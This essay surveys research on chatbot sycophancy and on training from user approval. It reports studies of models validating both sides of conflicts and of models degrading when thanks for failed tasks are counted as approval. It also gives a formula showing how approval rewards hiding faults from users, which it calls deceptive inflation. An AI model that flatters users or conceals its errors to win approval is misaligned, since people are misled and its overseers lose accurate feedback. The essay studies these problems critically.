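A stronger disclosure would show her what the chatbot tells the other person in the conflict. If it told both of them that they were not at fault, she would learn that its verdict was little evidence that she was right. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. With no special instructions, the model told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of cases. When instructed to agree and validate as much as possible, it did so in 63%.

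Other people know what they are getting and want it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They had tried the alternatives and seem to have wanted understanding more than advice. Their choice is close to endorsement, although nobody had told them the chatbot would have agreed with anyone.

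In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who use chatbots for personal advice, some participants valued the affirmation because they had no comparable support from other people. Others disliked the chatbot being a "yes man". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar split in users' discussions of ChatGPT. Some thought of its support as a kind of therapy, while its repeated praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed. A thumbs-up from any of these ChatGPT users would look the same in training data, although only the one with the project was mistaken about what the praise meant.

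People do not always prefer more flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants' ratings rose as replies went from critical to affirming, then fell when they became openly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the two versions told to flatter no higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users a good deal.

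The version instructed to put accuracy first received an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60% and the most flattering version 9%. But Naveed and Fain warn that this does not mean people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Participants were discussing matters such as a four-day working week, so they never saw these errors, and they may have disliked the accurate version's tone.

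The best evidence that users discount flattery comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people decisions to make, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and let some consult a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together after using it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from the rest.

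They also tested a chatbot with a gap of 59 points. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. It narrowed the differences between people's decisions less than the ordinary chatbot did, so they had not discounted all of the extra flattery. A person can know that chatbots flatter without knowing how much a particular answer flatters her. She may also find it easier to discount advice about an investment than praise for how she treated her sister.

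### When thanks become lessons

In Kongsilp's experiment, simulated customers thanked a small model for failures they could not see. After 30 days of learning from their reactions, the larger of the two models tested completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%.

Some of that decline had another cause, since the success rate of models that learned only from real successes also fell, to 13%. This was perhaps because most of their training was on one kind of task. With three runs of each, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clearer on airline bookings, which both groups had practised. Models that learned from real successes completed 35% of these tasks, while those that learned from customers' reactions completed 2%.

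In a different experiment, Kongsilp's simulated customers did know the outcome. They asked a model to buy things in an online shop, and when it failed, some thanked it for trying and left. One version of the program that interpreted their reactions wrongly counted the thanks as approval. Three of the five models trained with that version fell to between 0 and 3 points out of 100 after the first night and never recovered, while models trained on the true outcomes reached about 62.

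These shoppers already had the facts, so disclosure would not have helped. They accepted a failure out of politeness, and the learner needed to interpret their reactions better. Kongsilp's next version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and four of five models then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. They had only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open. The airline customers are a harder problem, because the program had already interpreted their thanks correctly.

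### How a model gains from users' ignorance

Suppose that a share f of a model's answers contain a fault that would bother the user, and that she notices a fault with probability k. If she gives a thumbs-up unless she notices one, then

approval = 1 − f × k.

If 20% of answers contain a fault, and users notice half of those faults and approve of every other answer, approval is 90%. Halving the number of faults would raise it to 95%, but so would halving the share of faults that users notice. Training on approval favours whichever change is easier to learn, and it may be easier to make an answer sound confident than to make it correct. Lang and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, which they call deceptive inflation.

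The problem then reinforces itself. At the start, removing every fault would have raised approval by 10 points. Once k has fallen to 10%, approval is already 98%, so removing every fault would add only 2 points. As users notice less, improving a model raises its approval less, and a larger share of the approval it can still gain comes from hiding faults.

This also defeats a learner that corrects for what users miss. Suppose that it measured k correctly before training and estimates the share of faulty answers by dividing the complaint rate by 50%:

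| | Faulty answers (f) | Faults that users notice (k) | Complaints | Learner's estimate of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| After training | 30% | 10% | 3% | 6% |

The learner would conclude that training had removed more than two thirds of the faults, even though their number had risen by half. To avoid this mistake, a developer would have to measure k again after each round of training, for instance by checking a random sample of answers and telling the users who received them what was wrong.

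Users' habits may strengthen the loop. Cheng and colleagues point out that people who trust a flattering chatbot may consult it more and their friends less. Users sometimes learn that an answer was wrong when a friend disagrees, so having fewer of those conversations would lower k further. A company also has little commercial reason to intervene when it sees people returning more often.

It isn't clear that this is happening across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that their three risks became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but could not say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

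Users who dislike obvious flattery can mark it down, which gives developers a reason to limit it, but they can't mark down a fault they never discover. If a chatbot wrongly convinces a man that his brother is stealing from him, he may never find out, and his thumbs-up will stay in the training data.
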